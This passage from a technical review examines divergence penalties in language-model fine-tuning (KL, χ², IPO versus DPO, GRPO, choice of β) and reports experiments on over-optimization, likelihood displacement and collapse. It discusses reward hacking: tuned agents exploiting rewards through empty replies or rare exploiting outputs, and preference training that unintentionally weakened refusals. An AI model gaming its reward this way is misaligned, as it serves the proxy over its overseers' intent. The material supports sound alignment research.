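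Empty replies required little total divergence because the agent had to depart from Mixtral's usual behavior mainly at the start. Once a transcript contains several empty replies, Mixtral itself is likely to produce more. When the team doubled the length of the conversations and kept the limit on total divergence the same, the share of empty replies stayed about level at 10 nats and rose at 20. The behavior was at least as far from normal even though the divergence per token had halved, so total divergence is the more informative measure.

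The team argues that Mixtral must overestimate how likely silence is in real conversations. A divergence of 10 nats is enough to make an event certain only if the reference model gives it a probability of at least one in 22,026, and they doubt that even one teacher in 22,000 would keep answering a student with silence. This is plausible, but they didn't count such conversations in any data. The calculation also assumes that silence becomes nearly certain, while the 10-nat agents were silent only some of the time, which is possible even if the reference probability is much lower.

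They acknowledge that the experiment doesn't test the whole theory. The theorem requires behaviour that is simple because it earns a high reward, whereas silence earned a high reward but was simple for other reasons. The experiment does support the claims that an optimizer can push a predictive model into a simple pattern that its demonstrators would rarely show, and that the penalty does little to stop it.

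### Asking for help under uncertainty

Cohen and colleagues propose changing the reference model rather than the penalty, on the principle "Don't do anything I mightn't do". Their imitator keeps every predictor that is still plausible given the data and assigns each action the lowest probability any of them gives it. If three plausible predictors give an action probabilities of 1%, one in a million and zero, the imitator gives it zero. When the predictors differ, these minimum probabilities add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help.

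If the plausible set includes an exact model of the trusted person, the imitator gives no action a higher probability than that person would. A tuned model that stays within 10 nats of the imitator is therefore also within 10 nats of the person, and it gives zero probability to any action the person would never take. The set includes an exact model of the person with high probability if the threshold for plausibility is low enough.

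Nobody yet knows how to compute this imitator, even approximately, for a large language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of models might be a start, but hesitate to recommend one where a mistake could be catastrophic. They also concede that avoiding inhuman behavior could limit superhuman performance. This was one reader's main objection in a LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*: the plan works until someone wants an AI to do what they couldn't do themselves. Another reader replied that rewards have limits too, since one can't always extrapolate from past rewards to new situations. The first reader's objection seems stronger for tasks with a clear result, because a person can recognize a won chess game or a cure for malaria without being able to produce the steps that led to it.

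### Penalties that cost more for rare behavior

KL averages the log of the probability ratio between the tuned and reference models over the tuned model's responses. The chi-squared divergence, χ², averages the ratio itself over the same responses and subtracts one. If tuning raises a behavior's share of responses from p to q and changes nothing else, χ² is (q − p)²/[p(1 − p)]. The Rényi divergence of order 2, one of the penalties that Zhang and colleagues tested, equals ln(1 + χ²).

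| Change in behavior | KL | Rényi, order 2 | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery, from 20% to 50% | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| One in a million to 0.1% | 0.006 | 0.69 | 1.0 |
| One in a million to 1% | 0.082 | 4.6 | 100 |
| One in a million to 10% | 1.06 | 9.2 | 10,000 |
| One in a million to certainty | 13.8 | 13.8 | 1,000,000 |

The columns have different scales, so values are best compared within a column. Raising the rare behavior to 1% produces about a third as much KL divergence as the change in flattery, but about 180 times as much χ² divergence. The Rényi and KL divergences reach the same maximum when the rare behavior becomes certain. At 1%, the Rényi divergence is already a third of that maximum, while the KL divergence is less than one hundredth of it.

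Best-of-n sampling offers similar protection, since it can't make any response more than n times as likely. With 1,000 samples, the one-in-a-million behaviour can reach at most 0.1%. The divergence is at most 5.9 nats, but training with a KL budget of that size could raise the same behaviour to 48%. Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that best-of-n limits reward growth even for many heavy-tailed rewards.

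Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, connect χ² directly to the gold reward. Let ρ be the correlation between proxy and gold rewards over the reference model's responses, and measure each gain in standard deviations under that model. For a positive ρ, they prove that

gold gain ≥ [proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) × χ²)] / ρ

This is because the proxy can be split into a multiple of the gold reward and a remainder uncorrelated with it. Tuning can't raise the average of any quantity by more than √χ² standard deviations, so the remainder can explain only a limited part of the proxy gain. KL gives no such limit when the remainder has heavy tails. A penalty is still needed even when the correlation is high. In the poem example, the correlation is 0.99998 despite the rare exploiting reply, yet raising that reply's probability to 1%, where χ² is 100, lowers the average gold reward.

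In their test on language models, χ² had a much smaller advantage over KL. With a large reward model serving as the gold reward, training without a penalty lowered the median score from 16.37 to 9.16. The best KL penalty instead raised it from 16.37 to 16.81, and the best χ² penalty raised it to 16.94. The standard deviation across the KL runs was 0.27, so the difference between the two could be chance. Using some penalty mattered far more than which one, although χ² worked over a wider range of coefficients.

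*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) shows that if rewards span a range R, a KL penalty can let a response become roughly exp(R/β) times as likely as under the reference model, while adding a χ² penalty limits the factor to about 1 + R/β. This theoretical difference is largest when β is small. For R = 1.5 and β = 0.1, the factors are about 3.3 million and 16.

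Under a pure χ² penalty, defined with a factor of one half as in Huang and colleagues, the best model multiplies each reference probability by (r − λ)/β, or by zero if that is negative, where λ is chosen so that the resulting probabilities sum to one. In the poem example at β = 0.03, the exploiting reply has a probability of about 22 in a million, compared with 99% under KL. The two coefficients aren't equivalent, so it is fairer to compare the β at which this reply reaches 1%, which is about 0.065 under KL and 0.00005 under χ².

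At β = 0.03, the χ² penalty removes flattery and hostility completely, whereas a KL penalty always leaves every behavior of the reference model with some probability. Huang and colleagues add a KL term partly to keep probabilities from reaching zero. A χ² penalty also treats a rare exploit the same as a rare but excellent answer, so it would hold back both.

Some other measures of distance would be worse than KL. Cohen and colleagues show that a limit on total variation distance, which sums absolute differences in probability, lets a model shift as much probability as the limit allows to the actions that maximize reward, even actions the reference model would never take. A KL penalty keeps the probability of those actions at zero. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, KL was still the most popular penalty in 2026, and many alternatives had appeared in one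 generation of models and disappeared in the next.

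## What β does in direct preference optimization

In reinforcement learning, β is the price of each nat of divergence. DPO has no divergence term to price, and β appears only as a multiplier inside its loss. Let Δ be the difference between the tuned and reference models in the log odds of the preferred response over the rejected one. The loss for a single pair is then

loss = ln(1 + exp(−βΔ))

If labelers prefer one response with probability p, the average loss is lowest at

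Δ = ln[p/(1 − p)] / β

For p = 0.73, the log odds must change by about 10 nats at β = 0.1 and by about 100 nats at β = 0.01. A 300-token response has 300 next-token probabilities, so a change of 100 nats could come from shifts of about a third of a nat per token. These changes apply only to the two texts in the pair, and how much flattery changes in general depends on how the network generalizes from them.

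### Preferences without disagreement

As p approaches 1, the required change grows without limit, whatever the value of β. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) base their criticism of DPO on this in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a response that is always preferred must have an infinitely higher reward than the other response, so the optimal model never produces the other response, even if β is very large.

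People rarely all prefer the same response, but preference data often suggests they do, because a pair with only one label can't show disagreement. Even if 80% of people prefer one response, three labelers will all choose it 51% of the time. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trained a small model on three responses, A, B and C, with one label for each pair: A beat B, B beat C and A beat C. At every β they tried, DPO ended with all the probability on A. The probability of a response that loses every comparison also goes to zero. In a large preference dataset, where most responses appear once, about half of the responses lose every comparison.

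Reinforcement learning from the same labels is less exposed to this problem. Its reward model would also need infinite rewards to fit the labels perfectly, but in practice it underfits them, partly because engineers regularize it. DPO doesn't train a separate reward model, so it lacks that protection.

A real DPO run ends while Δ is still finite. The loss pushes Δ upward with a force of β/(1 + exp(βΔ)), which starts at β/2 and falls to a tenth of that when Δ reaches about 2.9/β. That is 29 nats at β = 0.1 and 290 nats at β = 0.01. For pairs with unanimous labels, β therefore determines where the push fades, but the model keeps moving past that point with further passes through the data.

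### A loss with a finite target

The alternative that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose, identity preference optimization (IPO), maximizes the probability of winning a comparison instead of the log odds of winning. A probability can't exceed 1, so the KL term in the underlying objective always has some effect. For a labeled pair, the loss is a squared error:

IPO loss = [Δ − 1/(2β)]²

This loss increases whether the model overshoots the target or falls short of it. If labelers disagree, a share p of the labels has the target 1/(2β) and the rest have −1/(2β), so the average target is (2p − 1)/(2β). The table compares the change in log odds, in nats, that minimizes each loss.

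| Share of labelers who prefer the response | DPO, β = 0.1 | DPO, β = 0.01 | IPO, β = 0.1 | IPO, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 2 | 20 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 73% | 10 | 100 | 2.3 | 23 |
| 90% | 22 | 220 | 4 | 40 |
| 99% | 46 | 460 | 4.9 | 49 |
| 100% | no limit | no limit | 5 | 50 |

Going from 90% to 99% agreement adds more to the required change than going from 50% to 90% under DPO, but much less under IPO. If the reference model gives two responses equal probability and one is always preferred, IPO gives the preferred response a probability of 62% at β = 1 and 99.3% at β = 0.1, while DPO's optimum is 100% at both.

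IPO also makes it easy to tell which of the reference model's rankings can survive. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that the target for the tuned model's log odds is the reference model's log odds plus a fixed margin. Suppose the reference model favors the rejected response by 20 nats. At β = 0.1, IPO adds only 5 nats, so the rejected response remains more probable. Reversing the ranking requires a β below 0.025.

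*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) uses a version of IPO in its safety training for the same reason, that DPO's implicit reward is unbounded and can dominate the KL term. But better control of divergence doesn't guarantee better answers. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a comparison on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which GPT-4 judges a model's answers against GPT-4's own. The length-corrected win rates were 20.3% for IPO and 26.8% for DPO when training started from a Mistral model, and 35.6% and 40.3% when it started from Llama 3. IPO was slightly ahead on another benchmark, MT-Bench.

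### Over-optimization without a reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) ran the broadest early sweep of β. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using 92,000 preference pairs. For each size, they tried seven values of β with each of three losses: DPO, IPO and SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration), whose loss is 1 − βΔ until that reaches zero. They then had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries of 256 new posts with the human-written ones.

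With all three losses, the win rate rose with divergence up to a point and then fell. The curve that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning also described these results well. Runs with a small β, which allowed more divergence, did best after training on about a quarter of the data. After that, the divergence kept growing while the summaries got worse. The team found a similar rise and fall for DPO and SLiC with a different 2-billion-parameter model trained on chat data.

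At a given β, the 1-billion-parameter model diverged furthest and over-optimized almost immediately. IPO generally diverged less than the other two losses, and at 6.9 billion parameters it showed little or no over-optimization. This supports the argument for a finite target, but SLiC performed much like DPO even though its target is also finite, since it stops increasing Δ once Δ reaches 1/β. Unlike IPO, SLiC does not bring the model back after an overshoot, which may matter more than whether the target is finite.

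Training statistics, including the loss, were little help in choosing β. For DPO and SLiC, the share of pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly was almost unrelated to the win rate. For IPO the two were weakly related, but only because larger models did better on both.

The team also measured how much of the change in the models length could explain. For each tuned model's own summaries, they regressed the log ratio between the tuned and reference probabilities on token count. Length explained more of the variation in smaller models and, at every size, in runs with a tight divergence budget. They suggest that a model with little capacity or little room to diverge from the reference relies on the simplest feature that separates preferred from rejected responses.

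The tilted distribution doesn't predict this. In that distribution, lowering β multiplies every shift in log odds by the same factor, so for a fixed set of responses, length should explain the same share of the shift at every β. A large β may therefore preserve most of the reference model's dispositions, while the small change it allows is mostly toward verbosity. Correcting the loss for length changed the relation between divergence and win rate but didn't prevent over-optimization, so length cannot have been the only feature involved.

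### The reference model's rankings at small β

Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, measured directly whether the reference model's preferences between answers survive. They tuned two supervised models with 7 billion parameters, one based on Mistral and the other Tulu 2, on 64,000 pairs of chatbot answers that GPT-4 had scored. The table gives the tuned models' length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores and the share of held-out pairs in which the tuned model itself assigned a higher probability to the better answer.

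| β | Mistral: score | Mistral: better answer more probable | Tulu 2: score | Tulu 2: better answer more probable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.57 | 43.5% | 8.50 | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 49.5% | 9.38 | 46.2% |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 51.3% | 9.96 | 48.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 54.4% | 10.46 | 53.6% |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 60.5% | 7.86 | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | 70.4% | degenerate text | 68.0% |

The Mistral model scored best at β = 0.01 and Tulu 2 at 0.02, while the developers of both model families had used 0.1. These best values are approximate, since the Mistral score dips at 0.05 before rising again and the scores at 0.02 and 0.01 are almost equal. The drop at lower β is much clearer. Halving β from 0.01 to 0.005 lowered the Mistral model's score by about four points, and Tulu 2 stopped producing usable text.

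The implicit reward was higher for the better answer in 72% to 78% of pairs at every β, so the models had learned about equally well which answers people would prefer. They differed in whether the implicit reward gap, divided by β, outweighed the reference model's own ranking.

Suppose the reference model favors the worse of two answers by 20 nats, and training produces an implicit reward gap of 0.5 in favor of the better one. The implicit reward ranks the two answers correctly at any β, but the tuned model still favors the worse answer by 15 nats at β = 0.1, while at β = 0.01 it favors the better one by 30 nats. With strong regularization, most of the reference model's rankings survive, including many that the implicit reward reverses.

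A model's ranking of two existing texts is weaker evidence of what it will write than samples of its writing. Before DPO, both models favored the worse answer in most pairs, probably in part because every extra token lowers a response's probability and better answers are often longer. At β = 0.005, the rankings kept improving while the writing got worse.

Changes in the probabilities of individual tokens help explain the deterioration. Liu and colleagues found that DPO lowered the probability of most tokens slightly and of a few tokens enormously, and that a smaller β made the enormous drops more common. Among common tokens, the one that ends a response lost the most probability, so models trained with a smaller β generally wrote longer responses. At β = 0.01, the Mistral model's answers were 75% longer than before DPO.

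Removing the reference model from the loss made this worse. When the team rewarded a response's probability alone, the best score was 12.84 and the answers became 3.6 times as long as before training. So the reference model constrains DPO even without an explicit penalty, but only through the differences between responses.

### What preference pairs leave open

A loss that depends only on differences between paired responses can have many minima. In the poem example, suppose that every pair compares candor with flattery and no labeler sees a hostile remark. At β = 0.1, the loss is lowest when candor is 2.1 times as likely as flattery. A model with 68% candor, 32% flattery and no hostility meets this condition, and so does one with 6.8% candor, 3.2% flattery and 90% hostility. A KL penalty would penalize the hostile model for diverging from the reference model by 1.8 nats, but the two models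 have the same DPO loss at every β.

Rafailov and colleagues give a general version of this argument. Each pair constrains one difference between log probabilities, and any dataset covers a tiny fraction of possible responses. If the model can lower the probabilities of the responses in the data without changing these differences, it can move that probability to responses outside the data without changing the loss. Contradictory labels are one case where this can happen. If A beats B once and B beats A once, DPO requires only that the two be equally likely. Each could have a probability of 50%, or both could be close to zero while an unseen response has nearly all the probability.

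To check whether training drifts in this way, the team trained a small recurrent network to choose paths through a branching tree, first on three example paths and then on a single preference between two of them. A large share of the probability moved to paths outside the preference data under DPO, IPO and SLiC, at β values of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5. Repeated DPO runs reached quite different solutions, as expected when many are equally good. Language models get far more data than one preference, so the size of the drift here is a poor guide to its size in practice, but the experiment shows that a larger β doesn't prevent it.

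Language models do stay near their reference under DPO, and in the Pythia sweep a larger β reliably led to less divergence. This must be partly because training starts at the reference model and takes a limited number of small steps. IPO has the same problem, because its target also concerns only differences. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that its solution is unique only if the data cover every response the model can give.

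### When preferred responses become less likely

The log odds between two responses can rise while both become less likely. If a preferred response falls from 10% to 5% and a rejected one from 10% to 0.5%, the log odds rise by 2.3 nats, and the combined probability of all other responses rises from 80% to 94.5%. Razin, Malladi and colleagues use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the probability of preferred responses (*Unintentional Unalignment*, 2024). They consider it benign if the probability moves to equally good responses and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

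Some displacement, a drop in the probability of preferred responses, is unavoidable in the usual recipe. Engineers often fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses first, so those responses resemble its own samples. Averaged over the reference model's samples, the log ratio of the tuned model's probabilities to the reference model's can never be positive, and it becomes more negative as the two models diverge. In the Pythia sweep, win rates at first rose as preferred responses lost probability, and fell only later.

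To find out where the probability goes, Razin and colleagues trained models to prefer one single-token reply to another, using one statement at a time as the prompt. When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to 0.01, averaged over ten prompts, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. When Llama-3-8B learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but other spellings of "yes" took its place, which is harmless.

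This happens because of how a network scores tokens. It represents the text so far as one vector and each possible next token as another, and a token's score is the inner product of the two. Training on a pair moves the text vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. Whatever the two token vectors share cancels, so the score rises for every token whose vector points along the difference.

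An example with made-up vectors shows how this can favor the opposite answer. The first coordinate measures agreement and the second plainness, with "No" at (−1, 1), "Never" at (−2, 0) and "Yes" at (1, 1). "No" minus "Never" is (1, 1). A step in that direction changes the score of "Never" by −2, of "No" by 0 and of "Yes" by +2. This raises "No" relative to "Never", which matches the preference label, but it also raises "Yes" relative to both.

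For longer responses, the team derived a similarity score from the model's internal vectors. They trained models on groups of 512 pairs with different scores. The more similar the two responses in each pair were by this measure, the more probability the preferred responses lost. In the least similar group, preferred responses gained probability. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, which earlier work had suggested as a warning sign, didn't predict the losses.

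The same mechanism weakened refusals. The team took unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, sampled two responses to each from chat models that already refused most of them, and labeled refusals as preferred to compliance. In more than 70% of pairs, both responses were refusals, and a reward model picked the preferred one. DPO on these pairs lowered the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4% on the training prompts, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. Rates fell by similar amounts on new prompts. A trade-off between safety and helpfulness doesn't explain the drop, because the training didn't reward helpfulness.

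A drop in the refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4% requires a divergence of only about 0.37 nats, so a KL penalty would not necessarily have prevented it. Generating responses from the current model and training on them, which offline DPO does not do, probably would have prevented it, because a reward model that favors refusals would have given the newly compliant answers low scores.

Raising β may not fix the problem either. At the start of training every pair has Δ = 0, so β scales the gradient without changing its direction, and many optimizers cancel most of that scaling. A larger β makes the gradient shrink sooner as Δ grows, but the first steps still move probability to the same outputs.

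Changing the data was more effective. When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the least similar responses, refusal rates rose. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss also prevented the drop but raised refusals less. *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) instead modifies the method so that engineers can control how the probability of preferred responses shifts.

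When the two responses in a pair are very different, a model can learn a difference that nobody intended. In *TrueBrief*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) trained a model with half a billion parameters to write faithful summaries, making each rejected summary by planting errors in a good one. With supervised fine-tuning alone, faithfulness was 0.73. DPO raised it to 0.77 when the rejected summaries contained false facts and a small amount of unsupported text. With false facts alone, or with false facts and a lot of unsupported text, it was 0.71. These differences are small, but they suggest that DPO works best when the two responses differ moderately.

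### A separate β for each pair

If pairs differ this much, a single β is unlikely to suit them all. ε-DPO, a method from Lee and colleagues, adjusts β for each pair. It estimates what the model's log odds for the pair would be if β were slightly smaller or slightly larger. This takes no extra training, because the method approximates scores for a smaller β by moving the current model's token scores a little further from the reference model's, and scores for a larger β by moving them a little closer. The pair gets the smaller or larger β for that step if that value would separate the two responses better. The average β over the batch becomes the starting value for the next step.

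For one-token responses, this test reduces to the sign of Δ. Extrapolating away from the reference model increases the log odds exactly when they have already moved in the right direction. The method therefore lowers β for pairs the model has begun to learn and raises it for pairs it still has the wrong way round. For longer responses, the test matches the sign of Δ only approximately, but Lee and colleagues found that pairs whose β the test would raise had smaller implicit reward gaps.

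Raising β for a difficult pair initially increases the pair's influence on the model, though it may look like a way to hold the model back. Within a batch, a pair's initial weight in the gradient is proportional to its β. A higher β also makes that weight fade after a smaller change in log odds, so a method that varies β changes both the initial weight and the change in log odds at which it fades.

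Llama 3 trained with ε-DPO won 46.4% of length-controlled comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 40.3% for ordinary DPO. An earlier method, β-DPO, reached 43.4% with nearly the opposite rule, raising β when the implicit reward gaps in a batch are large. Since both rules beat a fixed β, the gains don't establish which pairs need stronger regularization. The scores for the other methods also come from earlier publications, not from new runs under identical conditions.

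Lee and colleagues tested β at 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5 with a 2-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The best ε-DPO model beat the best DPO model. TR-DPO, which periodically updates the reference model during training, diverged more than either and did worse than ε-DPO at the same divergence.

### Why the best β varies so widely

*Direct Preference Optimization* used β = 0.5 for summarizing Reddit posts and 0.1 for its other language tasks. Later sweeps on chatbot data favored values near 0.01. The 0.5 setting did not come from a published sweep, but the range of values is too wide to be noise.

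Response length probably accounts for much of it. Δ is a sum over tokens, so a training change of 0.05 nats per token adds up to 2.5 nats over a 50-token summary and 20 nats over a 400-token answer. For βΔ to equal 1, β must be 0.4 for the summary and 0.05 for the answer. None of these studies varied length alone to test this.

The best β also depends on the quality of the reference model. When Liu and colleagues tuned the Mistral model with a stronger related model, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, as the reference, the best β rose from 0.01 to 1.0 and the score from 16.25 to 20.25. Tulu 2 also did best at β = 1.0 when Llama-3-70B-Instruct was the reference. A high β keeps the tuned model close to its reference, which is more useful when the reference is strong. The reference must also be compatible with the model being tuned. With the stronger Mistral model as its reference, Tulu 2 never scored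 above its starting point and produced degenerate text at β = 0.1 and below.

A stronger reference doesn't always require a large β, however. Dong (2025), in *Not All Preferences are What You Need for Post-Training*, tuned a 0.5-billion-parameter model against a 10-billion-parameter reference and got the best results at β = 0.01. The win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user questions, was 22.5% at that setting, 18.6% at 0.001 and 17.9% at 0.1. This method's loss counts only the 40% of tokens on which the two models disagree most in the relevant direction, so its β isn't directly comparable with that of ordinary DPO.

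The choice of β also depends on when training stops. A small β that is harmful after a full pass through the data may work well after a quarter of a pass, and a small model reaches the harmful stage sooner than a large one. Liu and colleagues saved the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, which may have made small values of β look safer than they would in a full run.

In all of these sweeps, the best β was the one whose answers a judge preferred most often, and none of the sweeps measured dispositions such as flattery or candor. The β that scores best on a benchmark can still change behavior substantially. The Mistral model's answers became 75% longer at its highest-scoring β, a change that the length-controlled score corrects for.

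## Where training departs from the predicted optimum

The tilted distribution is the optimum for a given β, but real training can miss it in two directions. A run can stay closer to the reference model than β implies if it ends early or never samples the responses that would replace the reference model's usual ones. It can also move further away if the network, the optimizer or the penalty's implementation concentrates probability on a few responses. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems, where a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0.

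### Runs that stop short

Most of this training uses GRPO (group relative policy optimization) or one of its variants. GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt, often 8 or 16. It scores each response by subtracting the group's average reward from the response's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes responses with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. If every response in a group earns the same reward, all the scores are zero and the model learns nothing from that group.

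Correct answers that the reference model rarely gives therefore become common slowly. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives the average course of GRPO when responses are either right or wrong. By its formula, raising the share of correct responses from one in a million to 1% takes about 100 times as many steps as raising it from 1% to 50%. The formula assumes unlimited samples, but with groups of eight, only about one group in 125,000 would contain a one-in-a-million response. Yet if that response were the only correct one, the tilted distribution at β = 0.01 would make it almost certain.

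PPO and GRPO also clip their updates. Once a token's probability has changed by more than a set percentage, commonly 20%, a sample that favors the change stops pushing it further in that update. This limits how far the probability moves in each update, but not over the whole run. Rising 20% at a time, a token's probability could go from one in a million to 50% in about 72 updates, and Rad and colleagues' runs had 1,410. They also show that when updates are small, clipping leaves the main direction and speed of training unchanged.

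### Why on-policy training stays close

When many solutions would earn full reward, training on the model's own responses tends to find one near the starting point. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen chat model on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. For each task they compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO, using many settings and no KL penalty. They tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, instruction following and programming. At similar accuracy on the new task, the GRPO models kept nearly all their earlier performance, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it substantially. The difference was largest in mathematics.

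The team found that divergence from the original model, measured only on prompts from the new task, predicted how much a model forgot. In the language models, a quadratic function of this divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. The best predictor was KL(reference ‖ tuned), which averages over the original model's responses. The usual penalty uses the reverse direction, KL(tuned ‖ reference).

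A cleaner test of the relationship between KL divergence and forgetting used a small network trained on images of handwritten digits and of clothing. The network was then trained further on the digits alone, with any even label counted as correct for an even digit and any odd label for an odd one, so many different ways of labeling the digits were perfect. KL(reference ‖ tuned) explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, compared with 93% for the usual direction, KL(tuned ‖ reference), and at most 58% for measures of how far the network's weights had moved.

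The team also used the digits to calculate which perfect labeling was closest to the original network. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. So reinforcement learning has no special protection against forgetting, and here it didn't reach the closest solution. When the team fine-tuned a fresh network on the reinforcement-learning network's outputs, the two forgot the same amount.

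Another comparison, on the chemistry questions, separated two features of GRPO, which learns from the model's own responses and also lowers the probability of wrong ones. A version that learned only from the model's own correct responses behaved much like GRPO, while a method that lowered the probability of another model's wrong responses behaved like supervised fine-tuning. GRPO's behavior therefore came from using the model's own responses.

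These benchmarks measure abilities, and an average score can hide losses in some that are offset by gains in others. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, found that models trained on checkable tasks, with the usual penalty or with none, could still solve only about 85% of the problems they had solved before. This finding is compatible with the benchmark results, because a model that solved 60 of 100 problems could lose nine, gain nine others and keep its score.

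### Why many recipes drop the penalty

If on-policy training already stays fairly close to its starting point, a KL penalty adds little, especially when a program checks the answers and there is no learned reward to exploit. Dymetman also cites recent work arguing that the penalty is too conservative for long chains of reasoning.

Open recipes differ in how they set β, the weight of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. *ARMOR* (Huang, Wu et al., 2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1 used β = 0.001 in 2025 and that DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO from the same year, removed the penalty. GLM-5 and Kimi K3 also have no penalty. The open-instruct training library has a fixed β of 0.05, according to the RLHF Book. Another library, TRL, has deleted its controller for adjusting β during a run.

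A β of 0.001 is close to no penalty. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 100 nats of divergence lower the training objective only as much as a ten-point drop in accuracy. DeepSeek-R1's recipe also replaces the reference model from time to time, which weakens the penalty further.

The argument for dropping the penalty is weaker when the samples come from an older copy of the model, as they do in large systems that generate and train at the same time. Shenfeld and colleagues didn't study this case. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) did, and found that a penalty of 0.005 could stabilize runs that were unstable without one.

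### How one correct answer crowds out others

Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, training on right-or-wrong rewards without a penalty ends at the always-correct model closest to the reference model. If the network can represent any distribution, this is the reference model conditioned on being correct, which is also the limit of the tilted distribution as β shrinks. Correct answers would then keep their relative frequencies even without a penalty.

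In their analysis of GRPO without a penalty, Rad and colleagues instead find that the correct solution that was most likely at the start displaces all the others. The conclusions differ because the two analyses model an update differently. *RL's Razor* idealizes training as alternating between filtering the model's responses for correctness and fitting the model to those that remain. Filtering preserves the relative odds of two correct answers, whereas a gradient step can change them.

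Suppose a model gives one correct answer 30% of the time, another 20% of the time, and wrong answers the rest of the time. If the network has a separate adjustable score for every response, a gradient step raises the score of each correct answer in proportion to its current probability. The first answer's score therefore rises 1.5 times as much as the second's. This raises the first answer's odds relative to the second's, so the next step favors the first even more. Random variation in small groups of sampled responses adds to the imbalance.

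This may be why nearly all of GX-Chen and colleagues' ordinary runs ended up printing only a 1 or only a 2, although both earned the same reward. However, Rad and colleagues tested their theory on accuracy with unreliable checkers, not on variety, and in a real network the same weights determine the scores of all responses. They also show that with any positive β, the model still gives some wrong answers. But their calculation assumes that the proportions among correct answers stay fixed, so it can't show that a penalty would preserve those proportions.

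### When the network cannot reach the optimum

Even a perfect optimizer can't reach the conditioned reference model if the network can't represent it, and Dymetman argues that networks usually can't. A network can repeat one correct answer by learning the next token at each point along a single path. But to give every correct answer in its original proportion, it must coordinate its choices at every point where the paths branch. For some simple tests of correctness, standard language models provably can't do this.

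Dymetman compares four possible models using an example with five outputs, of which only the first three are correct. The scores below come from applying the usual objective to his numbers.

| Model | Correct | Divergence (nats) | Objective at β = 0.1 | Objective at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioned reference model | 100% | 0.69 | 0.931 | 0.993 |
| Close copy of it with some errors | 93% | 0.44 | 0.886 | 0.926 |
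| Third output 88% of the time | 98% | 1.22 | 0.858 | 0.968 |
| First output only | 100% | 2.30 | 0.770 | 0.977 |

The conditioned reference model scores highest at both values of β. If the network can't represent it, the close copy is the best of the other three at β = 0.1 but the worst at β = 0.01. The best of the three at β = 0.01 is a model that always gives the first output, even though the reference model gave that output least often. The close copy scores lower than the model that favors the third output once β falls below about 0.064. With a smaller β, the same gain in accuracy can offset more divergence, and the easiest way to be accurate may be to repeat one safe answer.

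Dymetman also trained a tiny language model to write sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence was correct if its first and last tokens matched. The model chose the last token based only on the middle one, so it couldn't learn the rule directly, but it could still succeed by repeating itself. The table gives his entropy figures as an effective number of sequences, which is the number of equally likely sequences that would have the same entropy.

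| β | Effective number of sequences | Share of the most common sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.4 | 37% |
| 0.2 | 3.0 | 63% |
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 97% |
| 0.05 | 1.1 | 99.3% |
| 0.01 | 1.0 | 99.6% |

The conditioned reference model has an effective number of about 7.4, so at small β the trained model lost far more variety than accuracy alone required. Dymetman points out that the same small model could have come much closer to the conditioned one. But the version that was closest by one measure was correct only about 39% of the time, hardly better than the reference model's 35%, so variety and accuracy were in conflict for this model.

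A real language model is far more flexible than this one, but that may not prevent collapse. When Dymetman let the last token depend on both earlier ones, the model could represent the conditioned reference exactly, but gradient ascent from the reference model still collapsed at small β because the strong early push toward correct answers moved the model in the wrong direction.

### Penalties that only delay collapse

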